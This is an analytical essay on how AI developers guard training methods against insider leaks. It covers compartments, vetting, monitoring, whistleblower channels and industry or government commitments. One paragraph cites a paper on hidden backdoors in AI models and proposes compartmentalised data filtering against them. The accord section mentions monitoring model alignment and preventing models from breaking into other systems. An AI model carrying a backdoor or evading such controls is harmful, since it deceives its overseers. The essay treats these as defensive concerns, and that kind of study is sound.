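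Travel limits make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to meet a researcher in a country where the service can operate freely. They do little to keep a researcher from talking to a commercial rival's staff, who live in the same city and go to the same parties.

### The case for compartments

Suppose that each of n people who know a secret has an independent chance p of leaking it within a year. The chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one leaks it is:

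1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret that 500 people know has a 39% chance of leaking that year, and a secret that 20 people know has a 2% chance. The 0.1% is invented, but a smaller group is safer whatever the figure.

Compartments reduce the risk less for secrets that soon lose their value. If a secret stays valuable for three months, the chance that it leaks in that time is about 12% when 500 people know it and 0.5% when 20 do. Restricting it to the smaller group therefore lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points, compared with 37 for a secret that stays valuable for a year.

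Limiting knowledge of an important method to 20 people instead of 500 lowers the risk of a leak unless each of the 20 is at least about 25 times as likely to leak as each of the 500 would be. The smaller group may be a more attractive target, because an intelligence service that learns who the 20 are can concentrate on them.

#### Why leaks are not independent

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, but mass layoffs or a bitter dispute over the company's direction could make many people more willing to leak at once. An informant may also introduce the recipient to colleagues, or a recipient with one good informant may not look for another.

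Suppose each person has a 0.02% chance of leaking in a calm year, and a 0.82% chance in the one year in ten that isn't calm. The average is still 0.1% a year. The table compares this with the independent case, and includes a recipe that the developer has split into five parts, each known to a separate group of 100 people.

| What leaks within a year | Independent leaks | One bad year in ten |
|---|---|---|
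| A secret known to 500 people | 39% | 18% |
| A secret known to 20 people | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| All five parts of the divided recipe | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 180 |

Leaks cluster in the bad year, so more years pass without any. Restricting the secret to 20 people still cuts the risk about tenfold, though the simple formula gives twentyfold. Dividing the recipe protects it far less than the formula predicts, because one crisis can affect all five groups. A developer that relies on compartments should be especially careful when many of its staff are unhappy.

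### What secrecy costs

Five hundred researchers form 124,750 pairs who could discuss an idea. If the developer divides them into 25 groups of 20 and lets them talk freely only within their own group, 4,750 pairs remain, or about 4%. The loss to research is much smaller than this drop suggests, because most pairs would never have had anything useful to tell each other, though nobody knows in advance which pairs would.

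Summaries can replace some of these conversations. In the invented company, the researcher got an answer to her question at every level. But a researcher who hasn't seen the recipe may not know what to ask, and the person writing the summary may leave out a fact that would have changed her plans. Teams that can't see each other's failures may also repeat the same experiments.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, applies compartments to data filtering. One team might work on detecting spam and another on hidden messages, so that no insider understands the whole process. The paper acknowledges that compartments have downsides, and warns that the industry doesn't adopt many security measures because they reduce productivity. It calls the protection of algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

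#### The experts' disagreement

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL2 to be a minimal burden and ISL3 to impose noticeable constraints. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably fundamentally change how a developer operates, and some of their measures might need government help and years of preparation. ISL5's ban on working across top compartments is particularly difficult for AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from several areas.

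The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about the most expensive measures. They generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a given organisation.

Whether the compartments are worthwhile depends on how much time the secret would save a rival. A major training method might save a well-funded rival five months. Reducing the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to 2% would then lower the rival's expected gain by about 1.9 months a year. A 10% slowdown would set the developer back 1.2 months a year, so the compartments would be worthwhile. But if the rival might already know the method or fail to make it work, its expected gain from a leak could be only 1.5 months. The compartments would then reduce the rival's expected gain by about 0.6 months a year, and any slowdown of more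 than about 5% would outweigh that benefit.

This calculation gives a month gained by a rival the same weight as a month lost by the developer, and covers only one secret. A developer with several major secrets has more to gain from the same restrictions. It also has a good reason to apply them to a few projects and leave the rest of its research open.

### The arguments about vetting

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include background screening for sensitive roles at ISL3, and security clearances or an equivalent check at ISL5. Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to assess financial stability, foreign contacts, criminal history, substance use, employment history and social media behaviour together as risks. They also recommend dedicated security officers who understand clearances.

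Vetting misses some people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts thorough vetting as evidence that a developer has its risks under control, but cautions that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from insiders. Foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

Vetting can help even if it misses some people. If it halved each person's chance of leaking to 0.05% a year, the chance that a secret known to 500 people leaks would fall from 39% to 22%. Restricting the secret to 20 people would reduce the chance much more, but a developer can do both.

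Vetting may also drive good researchers away. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a security clearance can involve questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and that staff may need permission to attend a scientific conference abroad. The paper predicts that such requirements would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Developers could limit the damage by requiring clearances only for the few people who know the most sensitive methods, but those people often have the most job offers.

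#### Foreign-born researchers

At ISL5, a developer would share its most sensitive secrets only with people in one country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. The argument is that a foreign government can pressure a researcher's relatives who live there, and that investigators may be unable to check the background of someone who has lived mostly in another country.

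The argument against excluding foreign nationals is that AI developers recruit from all over the world. Suppose eight of the 20 people who know a secret are foreign nationals, and each is three times as likely to leak it as any of the other 12, an assumption chosen to favour exclusion. Excluding the eight would cut the yearly risk of a leak from 3.5% to 1.2%. But the developer would lose eight of the 20 people working on the method, and some of them might take what they know to a competitor.

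The Manhattan Project faced the same choice and relied heavily on scientists from Europe, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. The spy Klaus Fuchs was also born abroad, but Ted Hall, another spy, came from New York, so a rule based on birthplace would have missed him. Checking each person for debts, pressure on relatives or undisclosed contacts addresses the danger more directly, although it takes more work than checking passports.

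#### Monitoring after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor with a top-secret clearance, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. Supporters of monitoring concluded that a check before hiring was not enough, and American agencies later watched their cleared staff more closely.

Leaks continued anyway. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a top-secret clearance, shared classified intelligence in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Supervisors had already noticed him taking notes on classified material, but he kept his access. Critics can cite this case as a failure of monitoring, though supporters can reply that people noticed the warning signs and failed to act on them.

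Both men took material out of secure systems, so their cases are weak evidence about whether monitoring would stop someone who only talks. For an AI developer, the better lesson from Teixeira is probably to decide in advance who must act on a warning, since more surveillance would not have helped if nobody followed up on what colleagues had already seen.

Close monitoring may also lead researchers to stop writing down doubts and half-formed ideas, including doubts about safety, because they expect the security team to read their messages.

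### Whistleblowing

A whistleblower, unlike a passive insider, reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. People still disagree about whether Snowden was a whistleblower or a criminal, and a developer that treats every unauthorised disclosure alike will have the same argument with its own staff.

The amount of technical detail often helps distinguish a legitimate report from a leak. A researcher can tell a regulator that a developer skipped a safety test without explaining how the model works, and a rival would learn little from that report. Including the training recipe would help the rival and usually add nothing to the complaint. Sometimes the method itself is dangerous and the report has to describe it, so the researcher needs to find someone who may lawfully receive those details.

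In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But much of what worries AI researchers may be legal, and the provision doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2, under which staff should be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. Since the levels are cumulative, a developer that reads its employees' communications at ISL4 must still protect these reports. Doing both is hard because a system that looks for unusual contacts may also flag an employee who is talking to a regulator.

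A developer could reduce the conflict in several ways:

- The security team does not monitor the channels for reporting concerns.
- The people who receive reports are independent of the managers they concern.
- Someone outside the security team must approve any investigation that might identify a whistleblower.
- Every non-disclosure agreement, including those for individual compartments, explains what employees may still report and to whom.

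Canary traps need the same limits, because a marked document could identify an employee who gave it to a regulator as easily as one who sold it.

Compartments can also hide danger, because people who each see only part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. ISL5 makes this worse by barring staff in the top compartments from working in any other. Somebody responsible for safety should therefore be able to see across compartments, even though they will know more than security staff would like.

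Good reporting channels also help security. An employee with a grievance is less likely to take it to an outsider if someone inside will listen, and a colleague who suspects a leak needs a safe way to report it.

### What developers have committed to

In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for stronger security under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models (Anthropic, 2026). It planned clearance levels and compartments for sensitive information, "including training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run). It also planned an insider threat program and outside tests that would simulate an insider attack. The plans covered methods as well as model weights, but Anthropic called them non-binding.

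The binding standard was narrower, requiring Anthropic to be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal model weights. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security aim as keeping others from illicitly obtaining the weights. Anthropic first applied these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's standard counted employees among the attackers it covered, at first excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. After that, a researcher who explained a training method to a foreign intelligence service would have been outside the standard both because a state was involved and because no weights were at risk.

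Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, so the 2025 exclusion may no longer apply. The company now publishes detailed safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular reports on the risks of its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and asks why the roadmap's security measures are not in the policy itself. Anthropic changed the roadmap within six weeks, after meeting two of its goals.

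In March 2026 the company also published an updated anti-retaliation policy for whistleblowers. It adds ways to report violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels as its reference. Those levels address insiders from SL3 upwards, but RAND wrote them to protect model weights, so a developer could meet them and still share its training methods freely among staff. OpenAI's restrictions on access to projects, which the Financial Times reported in 2025, do protect methods from employees who don't need them. They resemble need-to-know sharing at ISL2, with some of the formal approval that RAND introduces at ISL3. They are an internal practice, so OpenAI can change them when it likes.

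Governments could make some of these measures compulsory. Gekker and colleagues point to Section 1627 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which covers security requirements for AI systems that the military buys. They see it as an example of how legislation could set rules on insider threats and staff vetting for defence contractors. Such rules would apply only to developers that wanted defence contracts.

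### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks developers of frontier models for four layers of protection:

1. internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
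2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

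As publicly described, the controls apply to models. The companies are to monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that models don't break into other systems. Mascellino's summary includes nothing on leaks by staff or on protecting training methods. A company could add measures for either to its minimum standards, but the published commitments don't require it.

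The audits will also give more people access to sensitive information. If 10 auditors and board members learned a method that 20 researchers already knew, and each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak would rise from 2% to 3%. An auditor can usually test whether a safety control works without learning the training recipe, so developers could avoid most of that increase by applying need-to-know sharing to auditors too.
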